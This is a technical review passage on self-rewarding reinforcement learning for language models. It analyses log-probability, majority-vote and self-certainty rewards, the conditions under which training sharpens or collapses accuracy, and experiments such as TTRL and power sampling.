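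A prompted judge is even less constrained. If it gives a score of 1 to the second of the three responses in the earlier table, that response rises from second place to 76%, just as it does with the human reward. A self-judge can therefore overturn the base model's ranking, for better or worse, which log-probability never does. Huang and colleagues' general framework allows such judges, and their lower bound covers the general problem because log-probability is a special case of it, but their guarantees of success don't carry over. They also left prompted judges out of their experiments, and their published version leaves these richer self-rewards to future work.

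### The favourite response and the correct one

These theorems concern the resources needed to reach the base model's most probable response. They don't guarantee that this response is correct, since a model that is confidently wrong can satisfy every assumption. Huang and colleagues found in experiments that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones, but this finding is limited to the models and tasks they tested.

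Later work makes the connection with accuracy exact. Write $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$ for the exponent and $P(\alpha)$ for the probability that the sharpened policy answers a given question correctly. Tomihari and Sato prove that the rate at which the true reward changes with $\alpha$ equals its covariance with log-probability under the sharpened policy. For answers that are either right or wrong, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite this as

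$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,\big(1 - P(\alpha)\big)\,\big(\mu_C(\alpha) - \mu_I(\alpha)\big),$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ are the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect responses. Further sharpening helps as long as correct responses are on average more likely than incorrect ones. In the limit, averages stop mattering, and everything depends on whether the most likely correct response beats the most likely incorrect one.

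These two conditions can conflict. Suppose a question has two correct responses with probabilities of 0.2 each, one wrong response at 0.25, and 35 other wrong ones at 0.01 each. The base model is right 40% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ accuracy rises to 55%, because sharpening removes most of the probability on the unlikely wrong responses. Accuracy then falls to 51% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 15% at $\beta = 0.1$, as the wrong response that started at 0.25 gains most of the probability. The expected self-reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. For this question, the strength of the KL penalty therefore determines whether training raises or lowers accuracy.

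Xiao and colleagues saw the best exponent vary in this way on 20 competition mathematics questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They sampled approximately from the sharpened distribution without training the model. Among the questions they plot, one reached its best accuracy only at an exponent of 16, the highest they tried. Another reached 100% accuracy at an exponent of 2, and three did best at intermediate exponents. RLHF with log-probability as the reward uses a single $\beta$ for all prompts, so it could not apply the best exponent to each question.

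Tomihari and Sato tested the covariance result with the same model and made-up rewards, some rising with log-probability and others falling. The gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance. As a control, they sharpened a network with random weights. Its average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Sharpening the trained model with an exponent of 4 raised its accuracy from 51% to 71%.

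The same dependence seems to hold for other confidence-based rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses a range of rewards computed from the model alone and concludes that they all push the policy towards a sharper version of its initial distribution. This amplifies what the model gets right where its initial confidence matches correctness, and reinforces its errors elsewhere.

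Knowing in advance which case applies requires comparing the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses, which takes labels. Xiao and colleagues avoid labels by using agreement among samples as a stand-in for correctness when they set the exponent for each question. But agreement is misleading when most samples share the same wrong answer.

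## Theory of repeated rounds: when the judge changes with the model

In many self-rewarding methods, each newly trained policy judges the next round of responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that this cycle overcomes a poor start with the log-probability reward, while *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* concludes that it can amplify errors with majority votes. The mathematics behind these seemingly incompatible conclusions is much the same, which is easiest to see in the case of perfect training.

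### What exact updates do

Suppose each round reaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference model and $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ as the reward. Every round then raises all probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{(1 + 1/\beta)^T},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model. At $\beta = 1$ each round squares the probabilities, and three rounds give the 8th power. Getting that far in a single round would take $\beta = 1/7$. Much of this speed comes from updating the judge. If the base model kept scoring and only the reference model moved, each round would add $1/\beta$ to the exponent instead of multiplying it, and three rounds at $\beta = 1$ would give the 4th power.

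| Rounds at β = 1 | Exponent | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.0006 |

As in a single round, the ranking of the responses never changes, so the base model's top-ranked response stays at the top. The judge changes between rounds only in how strongly it prefers one response over another.

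Accuracy can still rise and then fall. On the earlier question with two correct responses at 0.2 each and a wrong favourite at 0.25, one round at $\beta = 1$ raises accuracy from 40% to 55%. The next three rounds lower it to 45%, 25% and 5%, while the average self-reward rises every time. The training works as intended throughout, and the favourite is the same wrong response from the start.

The KL penalty offers less protection over repeated rounds than in a single round, because $\beta$ no longer determines how far the policy moves, only how fast, once the reference model moves too. Even at $\beta = 10$, where one round gives an exponent of 1.1, fifty rounds give an exponent of about 117. Repeated rounds also break near ties. If the favourite is only 1% more likely than its closest rival, nine rounds at $\beta = 1$ make it about 160 times as likely.

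### What finite samples can guarantee

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so each round misses its target somewhat and passes the error on to the next. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* tracks the process with a policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the most likely response of the policy after $t$ rounds. For the base model, $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient. The number approaches 1 as the policy becomes certain of its favourite on every prompt. In the table above, it falls from 2 to 1.02.

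The paper begins with a limit on what one round can do. For some sets $\Pi$ of models, any algorithm that uses $n$ samples must fail on a share of prompts of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where failing means that the favourite ends up with a probability of 1/2 or less. This is essentially Huang and colleagues' lower bound, solved for the failure rate.

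The theorem as printed refers to the new policy's own favourite response. That can't be right, because a policy that always gave the same response would then never fail, even if it had used no samples. The proof uses the base model's favourite response instead, and the limit holds for that version.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of responses in each. It requires $\beta$ to be of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ or smaller. (The paper's objective prints $1/\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, but its proofs use $\beta$.) With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own favourite a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less is at most about

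$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\sqrt{1/c} + s^{\,1-T}\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\right], \qquad s = \sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability of a favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival, also over all prompts and rounds. The formula omits logarithmic factors, including one in $|\Pi|$ that is large for a big network.

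Because of the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, using four times as many pairs halves the bound. The starting model's condition number appears only in the term with $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$. Each extra round divides this term by $s$, which is 3.3 when $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, so the dependence on the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

The proof gets there through a recursion. If the previous policy had a low condition number, its samples usually included its favourite, so the next round fails on few prompts. If a round fails on few prompts, the new condition number is low. Put together, these steps give a bound of the form

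$$\kappa_t \le A + B\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}},$$

where $B$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The square root brings large values down very quickly. With $A = 5$ and $B = 1$, a condition number of 10,000 would fall to at most 105 after one round, 15 after two and 9 after three.

But $A$ cannot be 5 in that example. The proof sets $A = 1 + 1/c$, where $c$ covers both the base model's favourites and the later ones. Since $\kappa_0$ is an average of numbers no larger than $1/c$, if $\kappa_0$ is 10,000 then $A$ is at least 10,001, and the recursion guarantees no improvement.

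The main bound has the same problem. Because $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is never larger than $1/\sqrt{c}$, removing the fading term can at most halve the total. With $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bracket is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. The fading would matter much more if $c$ covered only the later rounds. But that would mean assuming the first round had already made the favourite reasonably likely on every prompt, and a poor start makes that hard to achieve.

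Extra rounds also don't remove the limit on a single round. In the paper's formal setting, only the first round samples from the base model. Later rounds sample from policies that the algorithm has computed from the earlier data, so they add no new information about which response the base model favoured. If the first round misses that response, later rounds make the policy more confident in whatever replaced it. This outcome can still meet the theorem's criterion for success, which is the probability the final policy gives to its own favoured response, even if the base model favoured a different one.

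The guarantee covers the policy's confidence, not its correctness. A policy that answered "Paris" to every prompt with certainty would fully satisfy it. The paper largely acknowledges this, describing the early rounds as a search for internal consistency rather than for a true preference. As empirical support, it cites experiments, including Yuan and colleagues', in which most of the gains came early and then levelled off. But Yuan and colleagues used a prompted judge, not log-probability, and gains can level off for many reasons.

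### Majority votes and the first majority

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives the corresponding analysis for the majority-vote reward, with a new vote and a new reference model at every update. Let $p$ be the policy's total probability of giving the majority answer. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every response with that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales, so the new total is

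$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each update multiplies the majority answer's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 after one, two and three updates. If the correct answer is a different one that starts at 0.35, its probability falls to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes. The policy then converges to the base model restricted to responses that end in its initial majority answer. Responses that reach this answer through different working keep their relative probabilities, whereas the log-probability reward would eventually leave only one of them. As long as the majority answer stays the same, the changing judge makes no difference, because a label fixed at the start would produce the same policy.

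The theorem gives the speed of convergence as $e^{-1/\beta}$, the factor by which each update multiplies the remaining share $1 - p$. At $\beta = 1$ this is about 0.37. The proof supports this rate only for exact updates and only once $p$ is close to 1. In the example, the remaining share is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41, approaching 0.37.

Actual training takes a gradient step that goes only part of the way. If every step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the exact solution, the proof's factor near the end is

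$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big).$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ this is 0.94. Cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes about 35 updates, compared with two or three exact updates. The convergence is still geometric, but much slower than the stated rate. The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The theorem requires only that $p$ rise at every step, so $p$ could level off at 0.7. The proof assumes that $\eta$ never drops below some fixed positive value.

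It is reasonable to assume a stable majority when each vote uses many samples, but doubtful when it uses few. Suppose the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, with the rest spread over many others. In a vote of eight samples, the runner-up beats the leader more than a third of the time. With 1,024 samples, this happens only about 3% of the time. The leader still wins more often in both cases, so training favours it on average, but a few chance wins in early small votes could put the runner-up permanently ahead.

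The team tested the theorem with the larger number. They trained on four problems from a standard mathematics set, one at a time, taking 1,024 samples at each of 50 steps. The majority answers' shares rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. The majority answer stayed the same for all four problems, and in the first ten steps the shares rose every time. The test was small, but it shows that ordinary gradient steps can take a weak plurality almost to certainty.

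The paper extends the argument to other confidence rewards with a proof sketch. Many of these rewards have the form of a cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the model's distribution and a sharper one. The sketch assumes that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. For any two responses, the exact solution then multiplies the ratio of the higher probability to the lower by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their rewards. The more probable response therefore keeps the higher reward, and the next update increases the ratio again.

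This works for log-probability and for a reward equal to the probability of the final answer, but not for every reward in the paper. For example, the average log-probability per token can be higher for a less probable response. A ten-token response with a probability of 0.8 per token would earn more than a two-token response with 0.5 per token, although its total probability is about 0.11 and the shorter response's is 0.25.

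The sketch explicitly excludes self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions for being far from uniform. An improbable response can also score well on this measure if the model concentrated its probability on a different token at each step. The paper states, without proof, that self-certainty should still sharpen the policy.

### How both proofs can be right

Suppose a base model's most likely answer is right on 70 of 100 questions and wrong on 30. After enough ideal rounds, the policy gives that initial answer nearly every time on all 100. This is success on all 100 questions under a theorem about confidence, but under a theorem about errors the same policy is right on 70 and gives wrong answers to the other 30 with near certainty.

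Whether the training helped depends on the starting accuracy. If the base model's sampled answers were right 50% of the time, training raised accuracy to 70%, and "self-rewarding works" is a fair summary. But if the 30 wrong favourites were only narrowly ahead of the right answers, the sampled answers could have been right 75% of the time, and the same training lowered accuracy to 70%. The proofs don't show which case is more common.

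This picture treats every question separately, and the result of one of the team's checks doesn't fit it. They took a single vote on each of 1,024 prompts, with eight samples per prompt, and then made 1,024 updates towards those fixed labels. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. According to the picture, questions whose most common answer was already correct should have stayed correct. Making so many updates on old samples may have broken the model. But questions in a real network also share parameters, so training on one question can harm the answers to others even with fresh samples.

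### How many problems can collapse onto one answer

The same team found that majority-vote training was stable on up to 128 problems but unstable on 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. A change that moves all the answers in the same direction, such as a bias towards a particular number or format, receives a training signal from every problem, while a change specific to one problem receives a signal only when that problem comes up.

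In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The policy answers + with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where the logit $z$ is positive if + is more likely. Training uses the majority-vote reward with three samples per problem and no KL penalty.

To find the average update to $z$, consider one of the three samples. With probability $p$ it is a +, which pushes $z$ up by $1-p$ if it earns the reward. For that, at least one of the other two samples must also be a +, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it is a −, which pushes $z$ down by $p$ if it earns the reward, and this has probability $1-p^2$. The average push, or drift, is therefore

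$$F(z) = p(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] - p(1-p)\big[1-p^2\big] = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The drift moves the policy towards whichever answer is already more probable. It is zero at $p = 0.5$ and reaches its maximum of 0.096 at $p \approx 0.79$ (a logit of 1.32). Above that point it weakens, since a policy that is almost certain has little left to change.

Now let $M$ problems share one parameter $v$, so that the logit of problem $i$ is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The parameter $u_i$ affects only that problem, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly $v$ affects all of them. On average, training changes each logit at the rate

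$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \eta\left[\frac{F(z_i)}{M} + \lambda^2 \bar F\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar F$ is the drift averaged over all problems. The problem's own sharpening slows down as $M$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The shared term doesn't slow down, because every update moves $v$.

Suppose the policy leans towards + on half the problems and towards − on the other half, with logits of $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The pushes on $v$ cancel until sampling noise shifts every logit up by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4. The + problems then push $v$ up with a drift of 0.067, while the − problems push it down with a drift of 0.047, so $v$ rises and the shift grows. A common shift keeps growing as long as the drift increases with the size of the logit, which it does up to 1.32, and shrinks beyond that point.

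The policy therefore has a dangerous period, which lasts until the problems have sharpened individually. Let $a$ be the size of the logits and $w$ the common shift. During this period $a$ grows at the rate $\eta F(a)/M$, and $w$ grows in proportion to itself at the rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem:

$$\frac{d \ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 M\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Lambda = \lambda^2 M \ln\frac{0.096}{F(a_0)},$$

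where $a_0$ is the initial size of the logits and $\Lambda$ is the total growth in $\ln w$ by the time they reach 1.32.

Collapse onto one answer requires enough growth to turn a small accidental shift into one that overturns the policy's preference on half the problems. If $\Lambda_c$ is the amount needed, the critical number of problems is

$$M_c = \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(0.096/F(a_0)\big)}.$$

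Ding estimates from simulations that $\Lambda_c \approx 2.6$, which means the shift grows 13-fold. For an initial logit of 0.5, the drift is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, $M_c$ is $2.6/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 500 problems. The shift grows 1.7-fold with 100 problems and about 170-fold with 1,000.

The similarity between this number and the 512 problems at which real training went wrong means little, because nobody has measured the coupling in a language model, and a coupling of 0.2 would have given about 125.

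In this model, the policy can also collapse even though it is flexible enough to avoid doing so. Each problem has its own parameter $u_i$, so the policy could sharpen towards a different answer for each problem, and exact updates would make it do so. Small gradient steps instead collapse it onto one answer for every problem, because the shared parameter moves faster. The confidence guarantee can't distinguish these outcomes, since the policy is equally certain in both.

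### Simulations of the model

Ding simulated the model with random sampling, real majority votes and small batches of problems. The initial majority was correct on 80% of problems, and each of the two possible answers was correct on half of them. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level expected from giving the same answer every time. The chance of collapse rose from near zero to near one as the number of problems tripled or quadrupled.

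For the case worked out above, the simulations gave a threshold of 536 problems and the formula gives about 506. Since the 2.6 in the formula also comes from simulations, a better test is whether the formula predicts how the threshold changes with the settings.

| Setting | Range | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling λ | 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 down to 60 |
| Initial logit | 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 up to 8,740 |
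| Problems per batch, fixed step size | 8 to 128 | 355 up to 765 |
| Samples per problem | 3 to 16 | 548 up to 1,557 |

The formula works well here. In twelve series of runs with different couplings and initial logits, $\Lambda_c$ was between 2.1 and 3.6, although the thresholds differed by a factor of more than 100. Larger batches help only a little, because they reduce the initial noise without changing how fast it grows.

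Policies that started with logits of 1.4 or more never collapsed. Their answers did not change on any problem in 18 settings, most with ten times the usual amount of training. A policy that started with a logit of 2 on 70% of the problems and 0.3 on the other 30% did collapse, but only with about 14,700 problems or more.

Sharing parameters can also protect against collapse. In a network that generalises, practice on one problem may make the policy more confident in its existing answers to others, so the dangerous period ends sooner. When Ding added a sufficiently strong coupling of this kind, no run collapsed, even with 32,768 problems. Whether more data is harmful therefore depends on which kind of sharing is stronger.

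### A small Transformer

A real network has many shared directions, and they change as it learns. Ding therefore trained small two-layer Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding first trained them briefly with correct labels, until they were between 82% and 92% accurate, and then trained them by majority vote without labels, for 924 runs in all.

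One design removed the shared direction. The network processed both the original digits and a copy with the two halves swapped, then output the difference between the two results, so a change that raised the result by the same amount on every input cancelled out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding restored a strong shared bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least in this small network.

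The ordinary design often collapsed, especially with more problems. One version collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the starting policy less confident, also caused more collapses, as the theory predicts.

The simulation predicted individual outcomes much less well. Before each run, Ding measured the network's couplings and initial logits and put them into the simulation. In 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, the prediction and the result fell on the same side of 50%, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk, but much of that success came from identifying the networks with no shared direction.

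The predictions were also far too optimistic. The average predicted chance of collapse was 46%, but 71% of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. This is partly because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within the first pass over the data. The couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, and it is unclear why more of their runs collapsed than predicted. A developer could use such measurements to compare risks, but not to certify that a run is safe. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

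Ding also tested a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and kept accuracy close to its starting level. In the Transformer, none of the 24 runs with such a bonus ended up giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The networks gave confident answers based on some other rule that split the inputs evenly and was unrelated to the sums, so checking the outputs for repeated answers would not have revealed the failure.

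## Experiments with confidence and agreement as the reward

Training on a self-reward can help only if the responses that score highly tend to be better than the rest. Researchers can check this without training, by sampling many responses to each question and measuring how often the highest-scoring response is correct.

### Choosing the most likely of 50 responses

Huang and colleagues ran this check on seven models, most of them small: four of Microsoft's Phi models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The questions covered school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA) and college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question they sampled 50 responses and kept the one with the highest log-probability.

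The chosen response beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed. This is the fairer comparison, because greedy decoding also favours likely text and needs only one response. Every model improved on at least one task, and at least one model improved on each task, but in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, did so poorly on a task that their probabilities were a bad guide to correctness. The most likely response is also often a short one that leaves out the working, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on school arithmetic.

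Two other self-rewards generally did better: the log-probability per token, which doesn't penalise length in the same way, and the majority vote. There was room to do better still, since nearly every question had at least one correct response among the 50. (That is less impressive for the true-or-false puzzles, where 50 coin tosses would achieve the same.)

For four combinations of model and task that had looked promising, the team then fine-tuned the model on its own most likely responses out of 50. Ordinary samples from the tuned models were more accurate than greedy decoding from the originals. Phi-3.5-Mini had relative gains of 19% on MATH (which would take a model from 50% to about 60%), 12% on ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% (±6) on MATH, but its accuracy dropped sharply at first and took about 90% of the training to recover.

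These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from hand-picked combinations and the best checkpoint of each run. They also cover only fine-tuning on the best of $N$. Huang and colleagues didn't run the RLHF version they analysed, so the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from other teams.

### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

RLHF with log-probability as the reward converges to the base model's distribution raised to a power $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw approximate samples from that distribution without training anything. Their sampler writes a response in blocks. After each block it repeatedly picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the base model does the rewriting, the sampler always keeps a version that is more likely than the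 old one, and keeps a less likely one with probability

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{new} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{old} \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$, a rewrite that is half as likely as the old text has a 1 in 8 chance of replacing it. The method is slow because, with 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, it generates about 43 times as many tokens as the final response contains. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made it up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewrites where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

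Karan and Du compared their sampling method with models trained on true answers, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, sampling nearly matched GRPO. It sometimes did better on programming and general instructions, where the GRPO models had no particular advantage because they had trained on mathematics.

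A year later, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got much weaker results with three other base models. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning with true answers raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling.

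On the harder questions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), power sampling gave no consistent gain. On the 2024 exam, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.0% to 16.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 26.7%. Ten rewrites per block may be too few for responses of up to 8,192 tokens, which may partly explain the result. But the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Because the model assigns high probability to repetitive text, even a perfect sampler might have the same problem.

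The choice of base model probably explains much of the disagreement. Tomihari and Sato's 20-point gain from sharpening came with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Karan and Du also used but Zhang and colleagues did not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what training on true answers adds. They had Qwen3-4B answer 120 AIME questions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When they used the base model's own first choice at such positions, with the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. So a good part of the gain came from tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, and a reward for confidence does little to encourage those tokens.

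### Majority votes on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement as a reward for training. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the same questions it will be tested on, without the answers. The model responds to each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the responses and rewards those that match the label. New responses determine the labels as training proceeds, so the judge changes with the model.

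| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

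The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains in mathematics are large, though AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the 7B model's gain there amounts to about eight questions. Training the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers gave a training curve only slightly above TTRL's. Gains on the science questions were much smaller, and one model became less accurate.

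If the initial majority answer always won, as the convergence theorem for majority votes assumes, the trained model could be no more accurate than the base model's votes. The 7B model ended close to this limit on AIME 2024, where its first votes were right on 37% of the questions and its final accuracy was 40.2%, a gain of about one question. On AMC it went well past the limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a 2026 study by several of the same researchers, reports that the base model's majority answer over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time, while single responses after training were right 68.1% of the time. (The study labels these results AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones in the AMC column above.) Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training, presumably because practice on one question improved the answers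 to others.

Part of the gain also has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses were longest on the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, its responses to the easiest problems averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. The model probably needed to learn how to finish an answer, and training on a vote can teach that even when the vote is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

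Zuo and colleagues explain TTRL's success on hard questions differently. They argue that even a wrong label can give most attempts the right reward. Only 37% of the initial AIME labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Suppose the answer to a question is 7, and ten attempts produce 12 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote wrongly chooses 12, but the seven other numbers still correctly get a reward of 0.

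This is true, but it overstates the quality of the reward. In the example, 70% of the rewards are right, yet the update makes the answer 12 more likely and every other answer, including the correct one, less likely. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because the model's answers were right only about 13% of the time. A reward of 0 for every response would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

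### Rewarding confidence directly

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, but a confidence reward can score any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained on self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{h=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<h})\big),$$

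where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. They put this score into GRPO in place of a check against the true answer, and trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 MATH problems. The results for the 3B model, in per cent, were:

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
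| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the model trained with self-certainty as the reward scored within about three points of the one trained with the true answers, and the one trained with the majority vote came closer still. Self-certainty did best on the programming tests in the last two columns, which were not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer.

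The 1.5B model's results suggest that some of the gains came from fixing faulty output rather than from learning mathematics. Its score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1% without any labels. A model can't have learned school arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must have known it already. The base model tended to produce repetitive text in the chat format used for the test, and training on self-certainty corrected this.

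Other confidence rewards from 2025 use entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. EM-RL and RENT give a higher reward to responses in which the model was, on average, less uncertain about each next token. All these rewards have similar definitions, and their differences only become clear in longer training.

### Longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on each of three problem sets and tested it on competition questions from outside those sets. Its peak accuracy was about twice the base model's for all three training sets. When it was trained on MATH or old AIME papers, its peak accuracy matched that of the same model trained on true answers.

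The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that true answers eventually reached, and then fell steeply. With 16 problems per step, the decline began before the model had seen 10,000 of them. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the divergence from the base model both jumped. The model eventually wrote more or less random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

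Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximise this reward by giving one answer to every question. A model that gives the same correct answer each time it sees a given question also earns the maximum.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with GRPO, using 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, using the majority vote as the reward matched or beat using the true answers on all three tests. With further training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

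The team then varied four settings, and some made a large difference to the speed of collapse:

- With eight or fewer responses per problem, training stayed stable for a full pass over the data. With 16 it collapsed within 220 steps, and with 32 within 180. More responses make each vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards the majority.
- Sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the labels unstable early on. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, so 1.0 was the best compromise.
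- When the model made many small updates on each batch of responses before sampling new ones, it collapsed within 20 steps in the most extreme case. The later updates relied on votes by a policy that had since changed.
- A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

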